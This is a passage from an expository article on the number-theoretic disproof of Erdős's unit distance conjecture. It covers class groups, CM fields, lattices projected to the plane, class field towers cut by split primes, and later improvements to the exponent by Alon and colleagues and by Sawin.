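The proof first constructs many numbers of absolute value 1 in each field K. Each way of choosing one prime ideal from every conjugate pair gives a product of ideals, and some ideal class must contain many of these products. Any two ideals in the same class differ by a factor in K, and dividing that factor by its conjugate gives a number of absolute value 1.

Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published a similar argument in 2007, following a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. They also looked for two products of small split primes in the same class, but their aim was to bound part of the class group, the group of ideal classes. Alon and colleagues point out that Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed only one element and had to keep its denominator small. The unit distance proof needs a huge number of elements, and the size of their common denominator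 affects only the value of δ.

The next step turns these numbers into points in the plane. The complex embeddings of K come in f conjugate pairs, so one embedding from each pair is enough to record an element as a list of f complex numbers. The integers of K, divided by the common denominator, form a lattice in a space of 2f real dimensions. The proof takes the lattice points in a bounded region and keeps only the complex number given by one fixed embedding. No two points coincide, because an element of K is determined by its value under any one embedding. Two points that differ by one of the numbers from the first step are 1 apart.

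Mathematicians had already used lattices of this kind for other problems. Hendrik Lenstra built error-correcting codes from infinite sequences of number fields in 1986, and a year later Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman used similar sequences to pack spheres in high-dimensional spaces. Both problems involve many dimensions from the start. The unit distance problem is about points in the plane, where Erdős's lattice already lies, so there was no obvious reason to look at high-dimensional lattices.

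The last step of the proof is to show that there are infinitely many totally real fields L whose degrees grow, whose root discriminants stay bounded, and in which the same primes split completely. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 that there are infinite class field towers, which are chains of ever larger fields with bounded root discriminants. Hajir and Maire later found a way to make chosen primes split completely throughout such a tower. In 2021, they and Ramakrishna extended this method to infinitely many primes, more than the model's proof needs.

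The fields were not new, and mathematicians had already counted numbers of absolute value 1 in a fixed CM field. Alon and colleagues see the novelty in the first two steps, particularly in letting the degree of K go to infinity while counting such numbers. The combination also gives a result about sums of two squares. In any fixed totally real field L, the number of ways to write 4D² as x² + y², with x and y integers of L, grows more slowly than any fixed power of the whole number D. But for some fixed D, the number of ways grows exponentially with the degree of L as L moves up a suitable tower of fields.

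## From prime factorizations to points in the plane

The first two steps of the proof turn prime factorizations in a number field into points in the plane, assuming that suitable fields exist. The proof in OpenAI's paper requires a fixed list of t primes, each leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4, and a sequence of totally real fields L of growing degree f in which all these primes split completely. The class number h(K) of K = L(i) must be at most H^f, where H is smaller than 2^t and is the same for every field in the sequence.

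The earlier example of ten primes and H = 500 was invented to illustrate the sizes involved. The fields in the model's proof need far more primes.

### Choosing one factor from each pair

A prime q that splits completely in L has f prime factors there, each an ideal of norm q. Adding i to L splits each of these ideals again, because an ideal of norm q splits exactly when −1 is a square modulo q. This condition holds because q leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so r² + 1 is a multiple of q for some whole number r. For q = 13, r can be 5, because 5² + 1 = 26. Each ideal becomes a product P·c(P), where c is the conjugation that sends a + bi to a − bi. Together, the t primes give tf conjugate pairs.

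Picking one ideal from each pair and multiplying the choices gives 2^(tf) products, all different because ideals factor uniquely. Let Q be the product of the t primes. Multiplying any of these ideals by its conjugate gives a product in which both ideals of every pair appear exactly once as factors, so it equals the ideal of all multiples of Q.

In Q(i), f is 1 and every ideal consists of the multiples of one number, so each product gives a vector directly. The primes 5 and 13 give 4 − 7i, 8 − i, 8 + i and 4 + 7i, all of length √65. In a larger field, a product of ideals may not consist of the multiples of any single number, so it may not give a vector by itself. The proof therefore compares the products with one another.

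### The pigeonhole argument

Two ideals in the same class differ by a factor in K, so the proof needs many products in one class. By the pigeonhole principle, some class contains at least 2^(tf)/h(K) of them, which is at least (2^t/H)^f. This last bound equals e^(γf), where γ = t·log 2 − log H (natural logarithms). In the invented case, γ is about 0.72.

The field Q(√−23), which has class number 3, shows the loss on a small scale. It does not contain i, but the counting works in the same way. The primes 2 and 3 both split there, giving two pairs and therefore four products. One class contains two of the products, the multiples of (1 + √−23)/2 and the multiples of its conjugate, and each of the other two classes contains one. The pigeonhole principle guarantees that some class contains at least 4/3 products, and therefore at least two, which is the actual maximum here. Each additional prime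 that splits would double the number of products, while the number of classes would remain three.

Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* does this step without ideal classes. Each way of choosing factors determines a sublattice of the integers of the field, and for every w in it, w·c(w) is a multiple of the product of the chosen primes. By Minkowski's theorem, each sublattice contains a short nonzero w. Dividing w·c(w) by the product of the primes then gives an integer of the field that is small under every embedding. If there are few such integers, many of the w must share the same value of w·c(w), and therefore the same length. This version sorts numbers by length instead of ideals by class, but a larger discriminant is still an obstacle, because it makes the shortest vectors longer. That allows more possible values of w·c(w), so fewer of the w are guaranteed to share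 one.

### Numbers of absolute value 1

From the class with many products, the proof fixes one product A₀. Every other product A in the class equals αA₀ for some α in K. The proof then takes

u = α/c(α).

Conjugating u gives its reciprocal, so u·c(u) = 1. Because K is a CM field, this means u has absolute value 1 under every embedding.

With the primes 5 and 13 in Q(i), A₀ can be the multiples of (2 − i)(3 − 2i). The four choices then give four values of u.

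| Factors chosen | α | u = α/c(α) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 − i and 3 − 2i | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + i and 3 − 2i | (3 + 4i)/5 | (−7 + 24i)/25 |
| 2 − i and 3 + 2i | (5 + 12i)/13 | (−119 + 120i)/169 |
| 2 + i and 3 + 2i | (−33 + 56i)/65 | (−2047 − 3696i)/4225 |

The last u is the product of the second and third, just as its choice of factors combines theirs. All four have absolute value 1. For instance, 7² + 24² = 625 = 25².

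Although α already has absolute value 1 in this table, dividing it by its conjugate matters in larger fields, where α is not unique and its size can vary. In Q(i, √2), for example, 1 + √2 is a unit, so α and (1 + √2)α generate the same ideal but differ in size. Conjugation leaves every element of L unchanged, including 1 + √2, so any unit in L cancels from α/c(α).

Different products give different values of u, because the factorization of u determines which ideal A contains from each pair. If A and A₀ contain the same ideal from a pair, that pair cancels. If they contain different ideals, the factorization of u has one ideal twice in the numerator and the other twice in the denominator. Multiplying u by Q² clears every denominator, since each of these ideals appears once in the factorization of Q. In the example, Q is 65, and Q² is the 4225 in the table. Q² depends only on the t primes,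 so it is the same for every field in the sequence.

The proof now has a set U of at least e^(γf) numbers of absolute value 1, all with denominator Q². U need not include every such number. For example, 100 of the Gaussian integers divided by 4225 have absolute value 1, and the table lists four of them. Some of this loss is easy to avoid, and Sawin gets a much better exponent partly by working directly with numbers of equal length instead of dividing each α by its conjugate.

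### A lattice and a window

The next task is to find a finite set of points in which many pairs differ by a member of U. Erdős could use a grid in the plane because the Gaussian integers are evenly spaced. Alon and colleagues note that when K has degree above 2, infinitely many of its integers fall in any disc, so they lack this even spacing.

The proof therefore represents each element x of K by a list of f complex numbers, its images under one embedding from each conjugate pair. The integers of K, each divided by Q², form a lattice Λ in this space of f complex dimensions. Λ contains U, and every coordinate of every member of U has absolute value 1. The proof also uses a window in this space, the set of points whose coordinates all have absolute value at most R, which is a product of f discs of radius R.

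If x lies in the window, x + u may lie outside it, because any of the f coordinates can leave its disc. In high dimensions this happens to most points. Two discs of radius 10 with centres 1 apart overlap in about 93.6 per cent of their area, but when f is 100, the window and its copy shifted by u share only 0.936^100 of their volume, or about 0.14 per cent. This fraction shrinks exponentially as f grows, and the proof works only because the number of available u also grows exponentially.

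To count the pairs that stay inside the window, the proof shifts the whole lattice Λ by a random vector a. The shift preserves the differences between lattice points and makes the average counts exact. If one cell of the lattice has volume V, the shifted lattice has on average (πR²)^f/V points in the window. Without the shift, the count would depend on how the points of Λ lie near the window's edge.

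For a fixed u, both x and x + u lie in the window exactly when x lies in the overlap of the window with a copy shifted by −u. Every coordinate of u has absolute value 1, so this overlap is a product of f lens-shaped regions, each the intersection of two discs with centres 1 apart. Let ρ be the share of a disc that such a lens covers. The average number of points x that stay inside under u is then ρ^f times the average number of points in the window. Adding this up over all u in U gives

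average number of pairs = |U|·ρ^f × average number of points.

Here |U| is the number of elements of U, and a pair means an ordered pair (x, x + u). If every shifted lattice with points in the window had fewer than |U|·ρ^f pairs per point, the two averages could not satisfy this equation. So at least one of these lattices has at least |U|·ρ^f pairs per point.

The share ρ is roughly 1 − 2/(πR) and approaches 1 as R grows. The proof uses an R large enough that ρ exceeds e^(−γ/2). The losses at the edge then reduce γ by at most half, so some shifted lattice has at least e^(γf/2) times as many pairs as points. In the invented case, R = 3 is enough. The required R depends on γ but not on f, so the same window radius works for every field in the sequence.

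Sawin and the companion paper use a simpler count, which includes only the points x in a smaller window of radius R − 1. Adding any u to such a point leaves it inside the larger window, so there is no need to calculate the overlap of two discs. However, this count leaves out more points, because a disc of radius 9 covers only 81 per cent of a disc of radius 10.

### Projection to the plane

Let n be the number of points of the chosen lattice in the window. The proof keeps the first coordinate of each point, which is a complex number and so a point in the plane.

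The n lattice points project to n different points in the plane. The difference between any two lattice points comes from a nonzero element β of K. If an embedding sent β to 0, it would also send β·(1/β) = 1 to 0, but every embedding sends 1 to 1. So the two lattice points have different first coordinates, and their projections are different.

Pairs that differ by a member of U land at distance 1, because the first coordinate of u has absolute value 1. The count of ordered pairs can include the same two points at most twice, once in each direction. The number of unit distances among the n points is therefore at least

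½·n·e^(γf/2).

On average, each point has at least e^(γf/2) others at distance 1, which in the invented case is about 1.43^f.

All n points lie in a disc of radius R, however large n becomes, so they must crowd together. Points that almost coincide in the plane are far apart in some other coordinate. For instance, 29√2 − 41 is about 0.01 under one embedding of Q(√2) but about −82 under the other, so two points that differ by it can't both have their second coordinate in a window of radius 3. The final set in the plane doesn't include the other coordinates, but they limit how many points it can contain.

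### From the two counts to the exponent

The bound ½·n·e^(γf/2) depends on both n and f, but Erdős's conjecture involves only n. Removing f requires an upper limit on n.

Suppose β is the difference between two distinct points in the window. Since Q²β is a nonzero algebraic integer, the product of its absolute values under all 2f embeddings is a positive integer, so it is at least 1. Conjugate embeddings give equal absolute values, so the product over the f recorded coordinates is also at least 1. At least one coordinate of Q²β therefore has absolute value 1 or more, which means the two points are at least 1/Q² apart in that coordinate.

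This spacing limits how many points fit. Around each point, the proof places a small product of f discs of radius 1/(2Q²). These small regions do not overlap, and they all fit inside a product of discs of radius R + 1/(2Q²). Dividing the larger volume by the smaller gives

n ≤ (1 + 2RQ²)^(2f) ≤ (4RQ²)^(2f) = e^(Bf), where B = 2·log(4RQ²).

The bound can be very generous, but it has the right form. B depends only on the window radius and the primes, so it does not change as f grows. Taking logarithms gives f ≥ (log n)/B, and putting this into the count of unit distances gives

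u(n) ≥ ½·n·e^(γf/2) ≥ ½·n^(1+γ/(2B)).

Once n is large enough that n^(γ/(4B)) is at least 2, half of the gain in the exponent offsets the factor ½, so u(n) ≥ n^(1+γ/(4B)). We can therefore take δ = γ/(4B).

The proof must also show that n grows with f, since a bound for a few small sets would not disprove the conjecture. A set of n points has at most n² ordered pairs, and this set has at least n·e^(γf/2). So n is at least e^(γf/2), which tends to infinity with f.

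In the invented case, suppose the ten primes are the smallest suitable ones, from 5 to 89. With R = 3, B is about 143 and δ is about 0.00125. Nearly all of B, about 138, comes from the denominator Q². The denominator is therefore the main reason δ is small, but it does not affect whether δ is positive. Alon and colleagues stress the same point about their version, in which the number of unit vectors per dimension must outweigh the losses from the class number and the window but need not outweigh the denominator.

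The formula also shows that the construction does not contradict the proven upper bound of order n^(4/3), even though the rough calculation with the single prime 5 suggested about n^1.43 unit distances. In the full count, γ is less than t·log 2 and B is more than 4·log Q. Every suitable prime is at least 5, so log Q is at least t·log 5. The gain γ/(2B) is therefore below log 2/(8·log 5), or about 0.054, whichever fields and primes the proof uses, while the upper bound allows a gain of 1/3.

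According to OpenAI's paper, the proof first fixes the base field and the number of primes so that γ is positive. It then fixes the primes themselves, which determine Q, and the radius R. These determine B and δ. The proof lets f go to infinity only after all these constants are fixed, because the final exponent might shrink towards 1 if any of them depended on f.

### What the argument needs from the fields

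If H is at least 2^t, γ is zero or negative and the pigeonhole step gives no useful bound. With ten primes and H = 1100, for example, the average number of products per class could be less than one, and U might contain only the number 1. The field could still have many unit vectors, but this argument would not establish that they exist.

If the root discriminants grow along the sequence, the proof has no fixed H. Adding primes as f grows can restore the surplus of products over classes, but each new prime q adds log 2 to γ and 4·log q to B. Only finitely many primes lie below any given size, so log q keeps growing and γ/(2B) shrinks to 0.

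This is the situation in a one-page disproof by L. Alpöge, which *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* turns into a computer-checked proof. The disproof follows the same two steps, but its fields come from adding more and more square roots to Q(i), and the number of primes t grows with the degree. The logarithm of n is at most of order t·log t times the degree, and the logarithm of the number of unit distances per point is at least of order t times the degree, so the guaranteed gain in the exponent is of order 1/log t. This gain tends to 0 slowly enough to refute the stronger form of Erdős's conjecture, but not the weaker form.

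The third requirement is that K be a CM field. If K is totally real, conjugation does nothing, so there are no pairs to choose from. Alon and colleagues point out that if K is neither totally real nor CM but is closed under complex conjugation, it has infinitely many numbers of absolute value 1 with the same denominator. These are hard to use because their absolute value is 1 only under some embeddings. For example, a non-real root of x⁴ − x³ − x² − x + 1 is an algebraic integer with absolute value 1 under two embeddings, and so are all its powers. But under another embedding its tenth power has absolute value about 229, so adding that power to a point would move the point out of any window of radius below 114.

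Mythos's construction, in *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, uses a larger window, which weakens the resulting bound. Its starting field has both real and complex embeddings, so adding i does not produce a CM field. The unit vectors come from units that have absolute value 1 under the embeddings above the real ones. Under the other embeddings, their absolute values come in pairs whose product is 1, so one can be very large if its partner is very small. The window's radius grows as d², where d is the degree of the starting field, so that the window holds enough of these vectors. The logarithm of n is then about 4d·log d, while the logarithm of the guaranteed number of unit vectors is of order d·log log d. The ratio of the second logarithm to the first tends to 0, so this construction too refutes only the stronger form.

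### Why a picture would not help

OpenAI's proof contains no picture of its point sets, and the illustration in OpenAI's announcement shows the old rescaled square grid. An interactive web page, *Erdős unit distance problem*, shows dots for the new construction but labels them a "browser cartoon".

The crowding alone makes a faithful drawing useless. In the invented case with f = 100, n would be at least e^(γf/2), or more than 10^15, and all these points would lie in a disc of radius 3. A 4K screen has about eight million pixels, so each would have to show more than 100 million points, and the picture would be a solid disc. The averaging argument also proves only that a good position for the lattice exists, not where it is.

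A smaller field would give a set that someone could draw, but the theorem guarantees nothing interesting about it. The companion paper's version guarantees a gain only for enormous sets. It uses the single prime 101 and allows powers of each prime ideal up to an exponent k of about 7.6 × 10^17, so each conjugate pair gives k + 1 choices instead of two. The common denominator is 101^(2k), a number with about 3 × 10^18 digits, and δ is about 6 × 10^−38. Because δ is so small, n must have about 5 × 10^36 digits before the theorem guarantees an average of two partners per point, which is only slightly more than the average for points spaced 1 apart in a row.

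## Why suitable number fields exist

The construction needs infinitely many totally real fields L of growing degree. Their root discriminants must stay below a fixed value, and the same t primes must split completely in all of them. The fields come from class field towers, and proving that they exist reduces to counting the generators and relations of a group.

### Why the demands conflict

Root discriminants usually grow with the degree. Adjoining √5, √13 and √17 to Q(i) raised the root discriminant from 2 to 66.5, and each further square root would raise it again.

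Requiring primes to split makes the problem worse because it raises the smallest possible discriminant. An odd prime q that does not divide a splits in Q(√a) exactly when a is a square modulo q. This holds for half of the nonzero remainders, so each additional prime rules out about half of the remaining values of a. The smallest discriminant of any real quadratic field is 5, for Q(√5), but it rises to 69, for Q(√69), if 5, 13 and 17 must all split. For t primes, the smallest suitable a is typically of order 2^t. The resulting bound on the class number could then grow as fast as the 2^t choices that the primes provide, leaving no surplus.

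Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna (2019), in *Cutting towers of number fields*, give two limits on infinite sequences of fields, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. First, the root discriminants in an infinite tower of totally real fields cannot stay below about 215.3. The lowest bound they had achieved in an example was 857.6. Second, they quote a theorem of Yasutaka Ihara that the sum of (log q)/√q is finite when taken over the primes q that split completely throughout a tower with bounded root discriminant. The same sum over all primes is infinite, so the split primes must be sparse, though there can still be infinitely many of them.

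### From the root discriminant to the class number

A bounded root discriminant keeps the class number at most exponential in the degree. By Minkowski's theorem, every ideal class of a field of degree n contains an ideal of norm at most (C√A)^n, where A is the root discriminant and C is an absolute constant. The class number is therefore at most the number of ideals up to that norm. For Q(√−5), Minkowski's exact bound is about 2.85. That field has one ideal of norm 1 and one of norm 2, so its class number is at most 2, which is the true value.

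In high degree there are more ideals to count. The number of ideals of norm m is at most the number of ways to write m as an ordered product of n positive whole numbers. Adding this up for all m from 1 to X gives, apart from a factor exponential in n, at most

X·(1 + log X)^(n−1)/(n − 1)!

X is (C√A)^n, so log X is proportional to n when A is fixed. The numerator therefore contains a power that grows like (constant × n)^(n−1), but dividing it by the factorial in the denominator leaves only exponential growth in n. Since K = L(i) has degree 2f, its class number is at most H^f for some H that depends only on A. According to OpenAI's paper, log H is at most a constant times log A when A is at least 2.

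### Unramified extensions and towers

A prime ideal ramifies in a larger field if its factorization there contains a repeated factor. The prime 2 ramifies in Q(i), for example, because 2 = −i(1 + i)². Ramification makes root discriminants grow. If no prime ramifies, the larger field has the same root discriminant as the smaller one.

The field Q(i, √5) shows both cases, because it contains Q(i) and Q(√−5). Over Q(i), the prime factors of 5 ramify, and the root discriminant rises from 2 to √20, or about 4.47. Over Q(√−5), nothing ramifies, so the root discriminant of Q(√−5) is also √20.

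An extension is everywhere unramified if, in addition, real embeddings of the base field extend only to real embeddings. Such an extension of a totally real field is therefore totally real too.

Class field theory describes the extensions of a number field whose symmetries commute with one another. One of its theorems is that the largest everywhere unramified extension of this kind has degree equal to the field's class number. So a field with class number above 1 has an unramified extension larger than itself. If that extension also has class number above 1, the step can be repeated, and the resulting chain is called a class field tower. The tower above Q(√−5) stops after one step, because Q(i, √5) has class number 1. The towers of Golod and Shafarevich never stop, so their fields have unbounded degree, but all the fields in a given tower have the same root discriminant.

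### Counting generators and relations

The Galois group of an extension consists of its symmetries, the ways of rearranging the larger field's elements that preserve sums and products and leave every element of the smaller field unchanged. Q(i) has two symmetries over Q, the identity and complex conjugation.

To study a whole tower at once, number theorists fix a prime p and a starting field F, then combine all Galois extensions of F that are unramified everywhere and have p-power degree. If the Galois group G of the combined extension is infinite, the tower contains fields of arbitrarily large degree.

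One can prove that G is infinite from two numbers, without writing down a field in the tower. The first, d, is the smallest number of elements that generate G. The second, r, is the smallest number of equations between the generators, called relations, from which all others follow. For instance, a group of 32 elements generated by five commuting symmetries of order 2 needs 15 relations. Five make each generator square to the identity, and ten make each pair of generators commute.

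The Golod–Shafarevich criterion is that a finite group of this kind with more than one element must have r > d²/4, so one with r ≤ d²/4 has too few relations to be finite. The group of 32 elements satisfies the criterion, since it has d = 5 and r = 15, and 15 is more than 25/4.

The reason is easiest to see in an algebra, where one can add products of generators as well as multiply them. Suppose an algebra has five generators and six relations, each an equation between products of two generators. There are 25 such products, and the relations leave at least 19 of them independent. For longer products, each additional generator multiplies the count by five, while the relations remove at most six times the count from two lengths earlier. Starting with length 0, the guaranteed minimum is 1, 5, 19, 65, 211 and so on, growing forever. With seven relations, the same rule gives 1, 5, 18, 55, 149,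 360, 757, 1265, 1026 and then a negative number, which guarantees nothing. For d generators and r relations, the rule keeps giving positive numbers exactly when x² − dx + r has a real root, which means r ≤ d²/4.

Igor Shafarevich also showed that, for a totally real field F of degree m, r is at most d + m if p is 2 and at most d + m − 1 if p is odd. The limit d²/4 grows faster in d than these bounds, so a field with enough generators always passes the test.

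*Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* gives an example with p = 2 that starts from the field Q(√D), where D = 111,546,435 is the product of the eight odd primes from 3 to 23. There are at least six generators and at most two more relations than generators. With six generators, there are at most 8 relations, which is below the limit of 9, and the gap grows with more generators. The tower is therefore infinite, but the argument so far does not ensure that chosen primes split in it.

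### Forcing a prime to split

An unramified prime ideal splits completely in a larger field exactly when its Frobenius element is the identity. The Frobenius element is a symmetry of the larger field that acts like raising to the N-th power modulo a prime ideal of that field, where N is the norm of the original ideal. In Q(i), the Frobenius element of 5 sends i to i⁵ = i, so it is the identity and 5 splits. The Frobenius element of 7 sends i to i⁷ = −i, so it is complex conjugation and 7 does not split.

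To make a prime split at every level of a tower, one adds the relation that the prime's Frobenius element equals 1. This replaces G with a smaller group, and the corresponding tower keeps only the fields in which the prime splits completely. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna call this cutting the tower. The smaller group might be finite, however, and then the tower would be finite too.

The effect of setting a Frobenius element to 1 depends on the element. If it could serve as one of the generators, setting it to 1 removes a generator. For a group with 20 generators, this lowers the limit d²/4 on the number of relations from 100 to 90.25. The elements that are redundant in every set of generators form the Frattini subgroup, which is generated by the p-th powers and the commutators aba⁻¹b⁻¹. Setting one of these elements to 1 leaves d unchanged and adds at most one relation.

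To find suitable primes, we need only one finite extension of F, the field E obtained by combining all everywhere unramified Galois extensions of F of degree p. The Frobenius element of a prime ideal lies in the Frattini subgroup exactly when the ideal splits completely in E. The Chebotarev density theorem guarantees that infinitely many primes split completely in any finite extension of Q, including E. It is enough to check that the primes split in E, because the added relations then make them split in the rest of the tower.

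### The model's tower

The model used p = 3 and began with ℓ primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, such as 7, 13 and 19. For each prime, there is exactly one field of degree 3 that is Galois over Q and ramifies only at that prime. For 7, the number 2cos(2π/7) generates this field. These cubic fields are all totally real, and together they generate a field M of degree 3^ℓ. M contains another cubic field F, which ramifies at all ℓ primes.

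M is unramified over F, meaning that no prime of F ramifies in M. This follows from comparing their discriminants. With the primes 7 and 13, F has degree 3 and discriminant 91², and M has degree 9 and discriminant 91⁶. Both therefore have root discriminant 91^(2/3), or about 20.2, which is possible only if M is unramified over F.

For general ℓ, the Galois group of M over F consists of commuting symmetries of order 3 and needs ℓ − 1 generators. The group G of the full tower above F therefore needs d ≥ ℓ − 1 generators, and by Shafarevich's bound it has at most d + 2 relations.

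The model then chose about d²/100 primes q that split completely in the smallest Galois extension of Q containing E and i. This one condition has three consequences:

- q leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, as the construction of the unit vectors requires.
- q splits into three prime ideals in F.
- The Frobenius elements of these three ideals lie in the Frattini subgroup of G.

Forcing t such primes to split adds at most 3t relations, bringing the total to at most d + 2 + 3d²/100. This is below d²/4 once d is at least 7. With 100 generators and 100 split primes, for example, there are at most 402 relations, below the limit of 2,500. The model could have forced several times as many primes to split and stayed below the limit.

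The choice of 3 also keeps the fields totally real. If a real embedding became complex in a larger field, complex conjugation would give a symmetry of order 2, which a group whose order is a power of 3 cannot contain. The model's answer includes the bracketed remark that p = 3 "avoids all dyadic infinite-prime issues", which refers to this complication with powers of 2.

The 2^(tf) choices must outnumber the ideal classes, so t·log 2 must exceed log H. OpenAI's paper sets t to about ℓ²/100, so t·log 2 grows like ℓ². The root discriminant of F is D^(2/3), where D is the product of the ℓ ramified primes. Each of the first ℓ suitable primes is at most of order ℓ·log ℓ, so log D is of order ℓ·log ℓ. Adjoining i at most doubles the root discriminant, so log H is also at most of order ℓ·log ℓ. Since ℓ² grows faster than ℓ·log ℓ, t·log 2 exceeds log H when ℓ is large enough.

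The model did not calculate how large ℓ must be. A rough figure follows from a bound that Alon and colleagues use: the class number of K is at most K's absolute discriminant. For ℓ = 1,000, the gain t·log 2 is about 6,900, which is less than the bound of about 11,500 on the loss, log H. For ℓ = 2,000, the gain is about 27,700, which exceeds the bound of about 25,000. By this estimate, the proof needs tens of thousands of split primes.

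These primes are also very large. With ℓ = 2,000, they must split completely in a field of degree at least 2·3^2000. Only about one prime in 2·3^2000 does, so a typical example has more than 950 digits. Sawin points out the same weakness in the version that uses square roots, where the smallest primes that split completely are typically exponentially large in the number of ramified primes.

### A simpler tower over the rational numbers

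The companion paper uses powers of 2 instead of powers of 3, as Victor Wang suggested, and starts from Q instead of a cubic field. Q has no unramified extensions, so Alon and colleagues allow the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 to ramify. They consider all totally real Galois extensions of Q whose degree is a power of 2 and in which no other prime ramifies.

The root discriminant of L stays bounded because L ramifies only at a fixed set of odd primes. In an extension of this kind, each such prime p raises the root discriminant by a factor of less than p. The root discriminant of L is therefore below 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 = 255,255, however large the degree of L. Adjoining i gives K, whose root discriminant is at most 510,510. This is hundreds of times the best known values, but the proof needs only some fixed bound.

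The number of generators is the number of independent square roots that the conditions allow. Q(√a) is real if a is positive, and 2 does not ramify in it if a is a product of different odd primes and leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The primes 5, 13 and 17 qualify by themselves. The primes 3, 7 and 11 leave remainder 3, so they can appear only in pairs, as in 21 = 3 × 7 and 33 = 3 × 11. The remaining pair gives √77, which is not independent of √21 and √33 because √21·√33 = 3√77. There are therefore five generators, one for each of √5, √13, √17, √21 and √33.

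Before any prime is forced to split, the group has at most as many relations as generators, so at most five. The companion paper then forces 101 to split. For this to cost no generator, 101 must already split in the field that the five square roots generate. It must also split when i is added. Both conditions hold if −1, 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 are all squares modulo 101, and anyone can check that they are:

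| Number | Is the remainder, modulo 101, of |
|---|---|
| −1 | 10² = 100 |
| 5 | 45² = 2025 |
| 13 | 35² = 1225 |
| 17 | 44² = 1936 |
| 21 | 18² = 324 |
| 33 | 29² = 841 |

The new relation brings the total to at most six, as in the algebra with five generators and six relations. Since 6 ≤ 25/4, the group is infinite, and there are totally real fields of arbitrarily large degree in which 101 splits completely. A second split prime could bring the total to seven, which is more than 25/4, so this test would no longer show that the group is infinite. If a seventh odd prime were allowed to ramify, there would be six generators and the test would allow up to nine relations, which is enough for three split primes.

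### Why one prime is enough

The single prime 101 gives f conjugate pairs of prime ideals in K. Taking one ideal from each pair gives only 2^f products, far fewer than the bound of H^f on the number of ideal classes. After reading the model's proof, Sawin suggested using higher powers of the ideals. Each pair, P and its conjugate c(P), then gives k + 1 choices instead of two, namely the products P^a·c(P)^(k−a) for a = 0, 1, …, k. The f pairs together give (k + 1)^f products, which outnumber the ideal classes when k + 1 exceeds H.

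In the Gaussian integers, powers of one prime are a poor source of vectors, as the model found with (3 + 4i)/5. But when the degree grows, k can stay fixed. The number of products then grows exponentially in f with base k + 1, and this base only has to be large enough. The companion paper takes k to be about 7.6 × 10^17, which also makes up for the losses at the edge of the window. This gives as many choices per degree as 59 split primes with two choices each.

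The model's proof allowed only two choices for each pair, so it needed many split primes. Each split prime used up some of the room for relations. Letting more primes ramify made more room but also raised the class-number bound. The proof works because, as more primes ramify, the room for relations grows quadratically, while the logarithm of the bound grows only slightly faster than linearly. Alon and colleagues call this argument "unnecessarily subtle", because the trade-off can be avoided even with two choices per pair.

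Hajir and colleagues proved that infinitely many primes can split completely in a single infinite tower with bounded root discriminant, which answered a question of Ihara's. Their proof relies on Ernest Vinberg's sharper form of the Golod–Shafarevich criterion. If a group with d generators and r relations is finite, then 1 − dt + rt² is positive for every t between 0 and 1. For five generators and six relations, this expression is −1/24 at t = 5/12, so the group is infinite.

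The sharper form weights each relation by its depth. Every element has a depth, which is 1 for a generator and at least 2 for an element of the Frattini subgroup. The depth of a commutator is at least the sum of the depths of its two elements. A new relation of depth k adds t^k to the expression, so a deep relation adds very little. In the tower with 101, one can add a relation of depth 5, another of depth 6, and so on forever. At t = 5/12, all of them together add less than 0.022. The expression was −1/24, or about −0.042, before they were added, so it stays negative and the group stays infinite.

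Chebotarev's theorem, applied to a larger finite-degree field in the tower, gives a prime whose Frobenius element is this deep. Alon and colleagues first adjoin i to that field so that the prime also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The ramified primes never change, so H is fixed from the start, and one can take enough split primes to make 2^t larger than H.

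## How large the gain is

Neither the model's answer nor OpenAI's paper gives a value for δ, the gain in the exponent. Others have since raised the explicit exponent from barely above 1 to about 1.036. The upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3.

### The first explicit exponent

The first published value, δ ≈ 6.24·10^−38, comes from the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues. It is so small largely because of how they rounded one number.

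The proof uses powers of the prime ideals above 101, with k + 1 choices for each conjugate pair. It works if k + 1 exceeds 18r³/π, where r = 510,510 is its bound on the root discriminant. This threshold is about 762,316,628,416,213,961.33, and the proof sets k + 1 to the next whole number, which is only 0.67 larger. The guaranteed gain per degree of the field is the logarithm of the ratio of k + 1 to the threshold, about 8.8·10^−19. The bound on log n is about 1.4·10^19 per degree, and dividing the gain by this bound gives 6.24·10^−38.

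Doubling k + 1 raises the gain per degree to about log 2, or 0.69, and only doubles the bound on log n. The same formula then gives δ ≈ 2.5·10^−20. No value of k gives more than about 2.6·10^−20, because a larger k also makes the common denominator longer.

The companion paper's figure also can't be used to estimate the gain from the model's own construction. If 2,000 primes ramify and 40,000 primes split, each with about 950 digits (their typical size), the formula δ = γ/(4B) gives roughly 2·10^−6.

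### How Sawin reached 1.014

Sawin reworked every step of the argument to get a reasonable exponent. He proved that for arbitrarily large n, some set of n points has at least n^1.014114/C unit distances, where C is a constant. Three of his changes matter most.

One difference is the choice of lattice. The model's proof divides numbers by their conjugates, so its lattice has to be fine enough to contain the resulting fractions. Sawin avoids this division by finding many elements β of K with the same value of β·c(β). These elements have equal lengths under every embedding, and he rescales so that this length becomes 1. His lattice is a single ideal that contains all these elements, rather than the full ring of integers with a large denominator. With the same two choices per pair, each split prime q adds 4·log q to the bound on log n per degree in the model's proof, but only log q in Sawin's.

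Sawin also reduces the loss in the pigeonhole step. The ideals he compares all have the same product with their conjugates, so he can replace the class number of K with the relative class number, which is the class number of K divided by that of L. He then has to allow a factor of about 2^f for the units of L, but a theorem of Stéphane Louboutin bounds the relative class number more tightly than Minkowski's method would. Sawin's fields have a root discriminant of about 162 million, over 300 times the companion paper's limit, but he has to sort the ideals into only about 100,000^f classes, while the companion paper allows for (2.6·10^11)^f.

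The remaining change lets Sawin use small primes. For a prime to split completely without removing a generator, its Frobenius element must lie in the Frattini subgroup, which excludes almost all small primes. Sawin requires only that the square of the Frobenius element equal 1. In a tower whose degrees are powers of 2, squares always lie in the Frattini subgroup, so this relation never removes a generator. Such a prime may produce only half as many prime ideals as one that splits completely, but it can be as small as 2.

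Sawin's tower starts from the field Q(√D), where D is the product of the 13 odd primes from 3 to 43. To supply the vectors, he uses 22 auxiliary primes:

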